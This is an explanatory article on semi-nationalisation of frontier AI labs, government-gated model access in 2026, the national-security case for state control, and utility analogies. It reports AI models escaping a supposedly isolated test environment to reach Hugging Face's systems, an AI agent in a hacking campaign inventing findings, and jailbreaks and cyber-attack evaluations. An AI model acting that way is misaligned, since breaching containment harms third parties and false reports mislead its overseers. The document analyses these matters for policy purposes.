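# Semi-nationalisation of frontier AI labs and government-gated access to the best models

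## What semi-nationalisation means and how access to AI models is controlled

Semi-nationalisation is substantial state control over the decisions of a company that stays mainly in private hands. The state may hold a minority of the shares or none. Writers on artificial intelligence also call it soft nationalisation, and they mostly use the term for frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A government can influence these companies by buying shares in them, giving them orders or deciding who may use their models. Since June 2026 the United States government has had a say in which customers get some of the strongest American models. Such an arrangement is usually called gated access, which means that a developer supplies a model only to users whom it or a government has approved.

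In ordinary nationalisation, the state takes a company into public ownership and runs it, with or without paying the shareholders. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the American journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for expropriating the AI companies. According to the subtitle, the owners' compensation would be $20 and bus fare.

Regulation doesn't change who owns or runs a company. A legislature or agency writes rules for every firm of a certain kind, and each firm does business as it likes within them. The European Union's AI Act is an example. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, but does so under published articles of the Act. Companies can read those articles in advance and plan accordingly.

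Many arrangements fall between the two, with officials steering particular companies case by case. The American news site Axios described the Trump administration's conduct up to June 2026 as a "shadow AI policy", a series of company-specific interventions without clear rules. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) defines nationalisation very broadly, to include equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes. By that definition the nationalisation of AI has already begun, as Kalash says, but so has the nationalisation of most arms makers and many chip makers. A narrower and more useful test is whether officials can change a company's most important decisions about what it trains, what it releases and whom it serves. A power to hold back a launch meets that test,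 while a duty to file a safety report hardly does.

### Ownership, decisions and users

A state can own part of an AI company, control its decisions, or control access to its products. Ownership is a share of the company and its profits, usually with voting rights. Control over decisions is the power to set or veto what the company does, such as its training runs, releases, security and choice of executives. Control over access is the power to decide who may use the product. People tend to conflate the three because the state has all of them in a fully nationalised firm, but a state can easily have one without the others. For example, a government with non-voting shares owns part of a company but has no say in its decisions. A "golden share", a special share that carries a veto over major decisions, gives a government a great deal of control with almost no ownership.

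The June 2026 Cairo Review essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* draws a similar distinction. It treats the main issues as who holds the systems, who can authorise their release, how access is controlled and who makes the final decisions, with formal seizure at the extreme end of a continuum. Five arrangements show how differently these powers can be combined.

| Arrangement | Ownership | Control over decisions | Control over who may use the product |
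|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned lab | Full | Full | Full |
| Minority shareholding | Partial | From none to a veto, depending on the terms | None |
| Licensing regime | None | Over release, and over anything the licence conditions cover | All or nothing: the product is on the market or it is not |
| Government as a large customer | None | Informal, and as strong as the company's dependence | None over other customers |
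| Approved-user list | None | Indirect, through the company's need for revenue | Direct, name by name |

No American or Chinese frontier lab is state-owned. The fullest description of a state-owned lab is hypothetical. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out how the US government might run all advanced AI development as a single project, with a board that Congress would empower to approve or refuse the training of each new model. The Cairo Review agrees with many people in Washington that Beijing could take over China's leading labs overnight, but doubts that it has a motive, since it already steers private labs through registration rules, procurement, party channels and the supply of computing power. A takeover might also drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable.

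Minority government shareholdings have the most recent precedents outside AI software, above all the American government's 10 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake. Kalash proposes keeping such holdings passive, with votes capped or suspended. A stake on those terms would not be semi-nationalisation.

According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, China's registration process for AI products has turned into a licensing regime, which gives the government a veto over which products its citizens can use and what those products may tell them. The institute worries about an American equivalent. If a company with a finished model needs only official approval to start earning revenue from it, officials can ask for concessions in return, including ones unrelated to safety. The government could then influence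 the company's other decisions without taking any shares in it.

A government that buys AI models also has other powers over the seller, and its influence as a buyer depends partly on them. In July 2025, as Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute recounts, Anthropic became the first frontier lab authorised to run its models on classified American networks. The company ruled out two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected, and the dispute became public in early 2026. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can only buy elsewhere, but the American government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

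The approved-user list is the newest of the five. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June 2026 launch of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it notified officials. In the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) described the customers as approved by the administration. If O'Brien's account is right, officials were choosing a private company's customers without the government owning any of the company.

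It is also hard to distinguish such a list from a licence. Under the executive order behind the American system, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the section on frontier models may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing. Two think tanks from different political camps nonetheless concluded that the practice amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress made the charge in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

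### How a model reaches its users

How far a government can control access depends on where the model is physically stored. A trained model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of learned numbers, and fairly ordinary software for running them. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to ask someone to run it for them.

A developer can keep a model's weights to itself and let only its own staff use the model, for research or for writing code. Outsiders may not know the model exists. Rules about customers have no effect at this stage, but rules about who may use a model can still affect staff. For example, the export order that Anthropic received in June 2026 also covered the company's own foreign employees.

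The next-widest form of access is release to approved partners. Anthropic did this through a programme called Project Glasswing with its model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, using what it called "staged release" and "partnership-based model sharing", so that people had time to study each version before the next. RUSI sees the restrictions of 2026 as a consolidation of this practice. It considers the new element to be a government preview that comes before every other partner's and depends on a classified threshold.

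Most commercial models are available to the public through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the provider's computers. Chat applications work the same way. The provider sees each request, knows which account sent it, and can refuse it.

With an open-weight release, finally, the developer publishes the weights themselves for anyone to download and run.

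A developer can withdraw a model it offers through an API, but it cannot recall weights it has published. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The company said that hundreds of millions of people had been using the commercial model. When weights are published, every download is a complete working copy on a machine that the developer does not control and usually cannot locate. The developer can take down the original file, change the licence for future users and stop issuing improvements, but existing copies will still work. A government could still forbid their use on its own territory, but it would have to find the users one at a time.

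Someone who steals a model's weights has the same access to the model as if the lab had published them. Governments therefore have a reason to care about a lab's internal security even when the lab releases nothing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help.

Control over access often involves a third party, the cloud company that hosts the model. Many labs run their models on the computers of a few large cloud companies, which can see much of what happens there. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business alerted American officials to a possible weakness in Fable 5. The Cairo Review infers that cloud companies may become something like regulators, so that labs, cloud companies and governments would share control over release.

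The weakness was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a provider uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A narrow jailbreak works only in particular circumstances, while a universal one gets the model to help with a broad range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic suspects that no provider can yet build safeguards that resist every attempt. With an API, the provider can still watch for jailbreaks and ban the accounts that use them, but anyone with a model's open weights can retrain it to remove its built-in refusals.

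### From a "Manhattan Project" to many levers

The current debate about state control goes back to 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast a very fast advance to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Aschenbrenner thought the consequences for national security would be so large that the US government would bring frontier research into a single government programme, a "Manhattan Project" for AI modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses people at every kind of mental work.

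Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke replied to Aschenbrenner in August 2024. They agreed that the government would take more control but disagreed about the form. They noted that private American companies lead the field, and argued that advanced AI will affect the balance of power between states, including through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Because American governments have treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades, Cheng and Katzke predicted that they will tighten their hold on the labs as the models improve. They expected governments to do this one policy at a time, as events seem to require, gradually blurring the line between regulation and nationalisation. Cheng and Katzke called this process soft nationalisation and presented it as a forecast, not a recommendation.

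The main reason for the government to stop short of a takeover is that it would be unnecessary. Cheng and Katzke expected combinations of lesser measures to satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly every scenario, and left full nationalisation as a last resort. A takeover could also lose the United States its lead, which competition between several firms with different approaches had produced, and American policymakers had favoured private markets since the 1980s. The practical obstacles were also severe. Several frontier labs sat inside companies worth more than $1 trillion each, which had built their long-term plans around AI, and a complete takeover might have had to include the chip maker Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. Shareholders would fight it in the courts and in Congress.

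They sketched thirteen groups of such measures, from routine monitoring to the purchase of a whole company, and arranged each group from mild to severe. The group on customers now looks the most prescient. It starts with a duty to disclose major customers, followed by identity checks, government approval of important contracts, and then blacklists and whitelists. Under the most severe measure, a government agency becomes the sole distributor of the technology. The Cairo Review later proposed an order of escalation for the whole field. The state first demands to see what the labs are doing, then attaches conditions to training and release, then draws the labs into classified and military work. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all these steps fail or a crisis intervenes. Trusted-user schemes belong to the second stage.

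Soon after publication, a reader pointed out to Cheng and Katzke that if government contracts and ordinary oversight count as levers, almost any policy towards AI confirms their forecast. They conceded that "soft nationalization" was a poor name for the milder measures. Their thesis still includes a claim that events could contradict, which is that state control will deepen and reach decisions that companies regard as their own, but the state will leave the companies in private hands. The events of 2026 tested that claim, a year earlier than the first of the scenarios Cheng and Katzke had used to illustrate it.

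### The events of 2026 in outline

- April: Anthropic restricts its Mythos model to selected partners.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary government previews of models with advanced cyber capabilities.
- 12 June: Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to an export order.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, hours before Anthropic announces a partial return of Mythos 5.
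- Early July: OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 more widely after a federal evaluation, according to Quartz (2026).
- 17 July: CNBC reports, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the choice of early users has moved from the labs to the White House.
- Early August: the administration completes its voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.
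- 13 October: the framework is still unpublished, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, observes.

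## The national-security case for state control, and the objections

People who want the state to control frontier labs mostly appeal to national security. Their argument needs four premises:

1. The best models give whoever holds them military, intelligence or cyber power.
2. Private companies cannot reliably secure such models or restrain their use.
3. A state that alone holds the best models gains a lead that lasts long enough to matter.
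4. State control would work better than the alternatives.

These premises support different amounts of control. If a model is dangerous because of a few things it can do, such as breaking into computer networks, the government has a reason to control those uses and can otherwise leave the company alone. Controlling a whole company, including its research plans and staff, needs a stronger reason, for example that the country must keep its lead in AI.

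### Cyber power

Most of the public evidence that AI models give states power comes from tests of cyberattacks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how publicly available models performed in a realistic simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and the number of steps they completed rose nearly sixfold. A full attempt cost about £65. However, no public model finished the attack. The models did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and when they had to manage several processes at once. They were also noisy, which made them fairly easy to detect.

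These numbers closely match AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, so the NCSC was probably describing the same tests. AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests frontier models. It ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated corporate network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. With the same computing budget for each model, the average rose over that period from 1.7 steps to 9.8, which is less than a third of the attack. The best single run completed 22 steps, so "more than half" probably describes a very good run, not a typical one. AISI also found that attackers can get better results by spending more on computing. A tenfold increase in the budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent and required no particular skill from the operator.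 Against a simulated industrial control system, even the newest models averaged fewer than 1.5 of 7 steps.

A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview soon exceeded those limits. In later tests by AISI, it completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Real networks are harder to attack than simulated ones, especially if someone is defending them. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark published in June, found that frontier systems could exploit real flaws in web software and move through networks resembling a company's. But they also missed hidden points of entry, varied a lot between runs, struggled with long chains of steps after the initial break-in, and left warning signals when facing defences.

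At least one real AI-assisted hacking campaign is well documented. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations, and attributed the group to the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski say the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the human operators had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. The Cairo Review cites reports that the US National Security Agency has used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks.

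There is good evidence that models confer power in cyber operations, but less public evidence about other military uses. This supports government control over dangerous uses rather than ownership of the labs. The National Security Agency was able to use Mythos while Anthropic stayed in private hands, and the Chinese group was dangerous because of how it used a commercial product. Controlling uses is difficult, though, because a model finds software flaws in much the same way for an attacker as for a defender. The government or the company has to know who is using the model, which is one reason to give vetted defenders a head start.

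Some writers treat AI's danger as sufficient reason for a state takeover. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. The comparison is too weak to justify state control of whole companies, because the same AI model that can break into a network also writes ordinary software for businesses, whereas a nuclear warhead has no civilian customers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has made a similar objection about chips. According to The Cairo Review, he recommends them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb.

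### Security and restraint inside the labs

Companies might fail to prevent the theft of their models or to control the models themselves. The RAND finding on stolen weights strongly supports state help against theft, but a government can help guard a lab without running it. The Cairo Review predicts that the American labs will come to resemble defence contractors, which are privately owned but have security clearances, do classified work and have obligations to the government in a crisis.

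In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed embarrassing failures to restrain their models. In July OpenAI said that several of its most capable models had got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems. On 6 August Meta reported that its AI had also hacked another company, and the BBC described Meta as the latest firm to report such an incident.

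OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its training for two weeks. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that some of the company's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it introduced stricter isolation and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. OpenAI said it made the changes partly because an unreleased model, Astra, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework.

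Woodward and Rogoyski reject the claim, made in much of the press, that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. They say the models followed their operators' instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that the operators had not enforced any boundary. On this account, people at OpenAI made the mistakes of switching off safeguards and doing so in an environment that leaked. A state lab could make the same mistakes, and it might even have more reason to run models without safeguards, since a government that wants offensive cyber tools has to test what its models can do at full strength. AISI, a state body, has had to publish an incident report on one of its own exercises, in which it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. AISI's defence is that it exists to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. That is a fair defence, but a company testing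 its own models could also use it.

The reply shows that a state lab would not automatically be safer, but it leaves open whether anyone outside a private lab is checking it. OpenAI decided for itself how well to isolate its tests, how long to pause and when to resume. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But METR could examine the question only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published.

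Critics of the labs add that competition wears down good intentions. OpenAI and then Anthropic were founded by people who feared what other companies would do with AI, and Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives co-opted both. Anthropic can partly answer this criticism, because it held Mythos back from general release when it could have sold it, and it bans customers who misuse its models. A study by Anthropic covers 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. But the company bans accounts only after it catches them, and the people behind these had already used AI at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

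This supports inspection by someone with legal powers, and probably binding rules on how labs test and store their models. Approved-user lists would not have helped Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. Woodward and Rogoyski complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of public release and neglect how organisations deploy and contain the models. The state therefore has a reason to oversee how a lab handles its models, as well as who can use them. That does not justify owning or directing the lab. Ownership would also create a conflict of interest, because the inspector would work for the same government that set the lab's deadlines.

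### How long a lead lasts

The strongest reason to control a whole company is to preserve a national lead. A government can keep a hacking tool away from criminals with safeguards and vetted customers, but to stay ahead of China through every new generation of models, it needs influence over what the labs research, how they use their computers and how well they keep secrets. Seizing one good model would not be enough. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, calls such a model a depreciating asset and guesses that it would no longer be at the frontier within three months of a seizure.

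The best evidence that a lead could last, or even grow, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

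A lab with the best model can use it to build the next one. If that effect is large, a small lead can grow even if rivals make no mistakes. The public might not notice, because companies use stronger models internally than they sell. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include Anthropic's internal models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A government that believed a small lead could grow this way would want to secure the leading lab early.

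The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other labs, as Lorica reports. The comparison covers a fairly short period, March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be of little use for judging messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

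A bigger problem with using METR's finding to argue for exclusive control is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. For example, jhallard estimated in early 2026 that American labs were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both sides then double their speed, the Chinese labs cover those seven months of progress in three and a half, so the lead in time halves even though the gap in ability stays the same. If only the American labs speed up, the gap widens. METR's assessment does not show which of these is happening.

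The field's history suggests that rivals catch up quickly. jhallard describes the top American labs swapping places on the leaderboards within weeks. On AISI's corporate attack test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6, so Anthropic was ahead but was not the only lab with the capability. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, emphasises DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. It matched or beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The comparison is a bit unfair, because DeepSeek was matching an existing model and Amodei was talking about models that did not exist yet. Grogan also argued that returns to scale were flattening, but results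 since March 2026 have gone against that. DeepSeek does still show that matching an existing frontier model can cost far less than developing a new one.

Anthropic's redactions support the same conclusion. The company told METR it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If Anthropic is right, part of its lead consists of knowledge that a rival could use at once, and the lead would shrink whenever that knowledge leaked or a well-informed employee joined a rival.

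The lead is probably some months at present, with Chinese open-weight models still behind the best closed ones on cyber tests. A lead of a few months gives defenders valuable time to repair software before attackers get an equally good model. It is of little use for lasting military superiority unless the leader's advantage compounds, which nobody has yet shown. This premise therefore supports temporary limits on a dangerous model better than it supports permanent control of a company.

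### What a state project would change

The most ambitious proposal is to merge frontier research into one government project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction on the present course. They think one authority could impose safeguards on all the work and that dangerous models would spread less. They nonetheless advise against the project because of its risks, and would prefer an international halt to frontier development.

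| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or otherwise harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private labs | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Compared with light regulation, the project improves only the rating for misuse. The ratings for war and harmful rule get worse, and the rating for loss of control is unchanged, presumably because a government in a race has as much reason to hurry as a company. These ratings are judgements, and other researchers would rate the risks differently. Gated access is also meant to reduce misuse, so a government might get much of the benefit without the project.

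Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a centralised project is a good idea, and asks how to make one less dangerous. She would require staff to report dangerous capabilities to the leadership at set intervals and whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount. Staff would have a protected channel for dissent and could trigger an emergency pause. A team separate from the managers would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Other staff would prepare for theft of the weights, military threats from rivals and an attempt by insiders to seize power. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Most of these measures would also work in a private lab if Congress required them, so they do not by themselves justify a government takeover.

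Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships). He argues that both rest on the assumption that AI is too important for competitive markets. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work, because many firms try different things and most failures hurt only their backers. A government that part-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and it would make those choices politically. He believes the history of state control over communications technology shows that such control harmed competition, innovation and free speech. He prefers to address AI's risks through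 broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

This is a good argument against controlling a whole company, since frontier research is full of guesses about what will work. jhallard says a depressingly large part of any lab's success comes down to luck. The argument is weaker against controlling dangerous uses, because the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to take part, whereas an experiment with a new chatbot mostly puts the firm's own money at risk. Thierer's preference for general rules leaves room for limits on such uses, but it counts against a secret list of approved customers.

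Another objection is that state control concentrates power in the one institution that already has police and armed forces. In the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the company could refuse to support mass surveillance of Americans because it was separate from the government. If the state had owned the lab, the officials who wanted the surveillance could have ordered it. A private veto has a weakness, since nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The Cairo Review also expects the government to tolerate such vetoes less as the models become indispensable. But a country that wanted a check on surveillance would do better to write one into law than to give the same officials both the models and the decision about whether to use them for surveillance.

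The practical objection is that the researchers would leave. jhallard describes this in a thought experiment where the government escalates its demands on Anthropic. The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, then the newest one, and finally compels the company to train a version without refusals. The staff deliver it but take twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, and reorganising their teams slows down everyone else. Investors then worry about political risk, and the company can no longer pay for the computers it has ordered. The government has to rescue it in exchange for board seats and more classified work, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

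This is only a story, and it depends on many steps that might not happen, but some of its assumptions are credible. Californian law lets researchers move freely between labs, and many of the best are rich enough not to need the job. Meta spent tens of millions of dollars on individual researchers and, by early 2026, had not regained a place among the leading labs, so a government is unlikely to replace a good team quickly. The threat is weaker if the government controls every American lab, because unhappy researchers have fewer places to go, though they could still move abroad or stop working. It might also weaken over time. If METR is right about how much AI now contributes to research, labs will depend less on particular people than they did a few years ago.

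The risk of an exodus is another reason to distinguish control over how models are used from control over a company. Researchers who would resign if the government forced them to change their model might well accept a rule that keeps it from criminals. A government can also benefit from AI without owning a lab. According to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government team is testing, as a user, how frontier models can help defend public-sector networks. If the government doesn't know enough about what the labs are doing, Congress could subpoena them, as Mowshowitz recommends in Anthropic's case. Supporters of a takeover would have to show that measures like these fail, and so far few governments have tried them seriously.

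### Whether the labs' warnings invite a takeover

David Sacks, an investor who was the Trump administration's adviser on AI, blames the labs for much of the pressure for state control. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported Sacks's reply that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that a large company can meet but its smaller competitors cannot.

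By June 2026 Sacks saw that even conservatives liked Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public take half of the largest AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that he now blamed AI chief executives for talking up the technology's risks without explaining its benefits, and joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax", though he did not support it. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes his warning in the same dispute that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style social credit system.

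The 2025 charge that Anthropic was cleverly manipulating the government does not fit well with the 2026 charge that it and OpenAI had foolishly provoked the public. Both could be true if the companies wanted some regulation and got more than they asked for. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, shares the worry about a backlash but puts more weight on jobs. Lichtenberg quotes him criticising companies that credit AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

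The labs answer that people need to know what is coming. According to 404 Media, Clark argued that sensible policy and public acceptance both require openness about the technology. In August 2026 Amodei denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of the public's gloom. He called it a crisis of trust and said the fairest criticism of the companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. He told critics who raised regulatory capture that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the frontier companies and spare smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue. In a part of the post that The Code reproduced, he supported testing models before release and a body like FINRA, the industry-run organisation that polices American stockbrokers. These measures are much milder than a takeover, but Sacks still objected that a new agency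 would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants quite strictly and still has more than 3,000 of them.

The labs have the stronger argument on cyber risk. The NCSC and AISI reached their conclusions by testing the models, and would have done so even if Anthropic had kept quiet. Sacks's charge is more convincing about rivalry between states. The Cairo Review points out that Amodei has combined his warnings about misuse with a claim that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. The warnings give the government a reason to restrict some uses of a model, but the claim about rivals gives it a reason to want the whole company, and gives Beijing a reason to treat American labs as part of a military project.

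## Are AI labs like electricity companies or railroads?

Most Americans buy their electricity from private companies, but state officials control those companies' prices, review their investments and stop them from turning customers away. This form of semi-nationalisation is more than a century old. People who want the state to do more than set safety rules for AI labs, but less than take them over, therefore often compare the labs with electricity companies, railroads or telephone networks. The comparison is useful for working out what a government might demand of a lab, but it fits gated access badly, because legislators regulated utilities partly to stop them from choosing their customers.

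### What utility regulators do

Lawyers call the relationship between a utility and its regulator a "regulatory compact". The company accepts duties and price limits. In return, it usually gets an area where nobody else may compete and a fair chance of making a profit.

A utility's basic duty is to serve everyone in its area who asks and pays. It can cut off a household that doesn't pay or has dangerous wiring, but it can't refuse a customer it dislikes, and it usually needs permission to abandon a service. AI companies benefit from this duty as customers. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* says that if AI becomes as important as its builders predict, regulators will have to accommodate the demand for the utility services it needs. The labs have no similar duty to their own customers and can generally withdraw a model when they like.

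Utilities must also treat similar customers alike. A factory may pay less per unit than a household because it costs less to supply, but two similar factories must get the same terms. Common carriers have both duties, so the law requires them to serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Congress banned unfair discrimination by railroads in 1887, after years of secret rebates to favoured shippers. Common carriage protects every customer, so it is broader than the antitrust rule that sometimes makes a dominant company deal with its rivals.

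Regulators usually control prices by calculating how much revenue a company may collect:

allowed revenue = yearly costs + (allowed rate of return × invested capital)

Yearly costs include fuel, wages, taxes and wear on equipment. A company with costs of $2 billion, capital of $10 billion and an allowed return of 9 per cent may collect $2.9 billion. If it spends another $1 billion on a power station and the regulator accepts the expense, it may collect at least $90 million more each year. The company therefore earns more by building, and a lab under the same rule would have a reason to prefer the most expensive data centre it could justify. Price control also doesn't guarantee low prices. American utilities requested a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), and about one in six households was behind on its utility bills.

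Reliability standards cover things like maintenance, spare capacity and protection against hackers. Congress authorised compulsory standards for the American high-voltage grid in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Such standards would transfer to AI more easily than the rest of utility regulation. A hospital or bank that builds its work around a model has good reason to want notice before the model becomes unavailable, and Anthropic's customers got almost none in June 2026.

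Finally, regulators control entry. A new company often has to prove that the public needs it before it can build anything. This prevents wasteful duplication, such as two sets of power lines down one street, but it also shields the existing company from competitors. The requirement makes sense only where competition is wasteful.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the electricity comparison to describe how AI will be sold. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* that Altman told an infrastructure conference in March that intelligence would become a utility like electricity or water, and that "people buy it from us on a meter". But a meter is only a method of charging, and labs already charge by the token, a small unit of text. When Altman repeated the comparison later in the year, Ridyard (2026) replied in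 *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* that electricity comes with many regulations and safety protocols.

Dellinger suspects that Altman was also hinting at public money. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had earlier said she expected a federal "backstop" for the company's data centres, though OpenAI's executives later retreated from the idea. Utility status would not automatically bring a backstop, since electricity customers pay for most of the grid through their bills. Railroads are a better precedent for subsidy. *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes how the federal government supported the transcontinental railroad with land grants and long-term loans, which the railroad companies used to build private empires. It concludes that public support should come with obligations to the public.

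By the spring of 2026 the discussion had moved on to regulation and ownership. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, an Atlantic article by Wong and Shroff, named Altman and Elon Musk among the Silicon Valley leaders who had publicly discussed AI as a regulated utility or as nationalised infrastructure. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has compared the labs with telephone and internet providers, which are regulated quite differently. American telephone companies have been common carriers for over a century. Federal regulators imposed that status on internet providers in 2015, removed it in 2017 and tried to restore it in 2024, but a court stopped them in January 2025. Treating a lab like an internet provider could therefore mean imposing a strict duty to serve or almost no duty.

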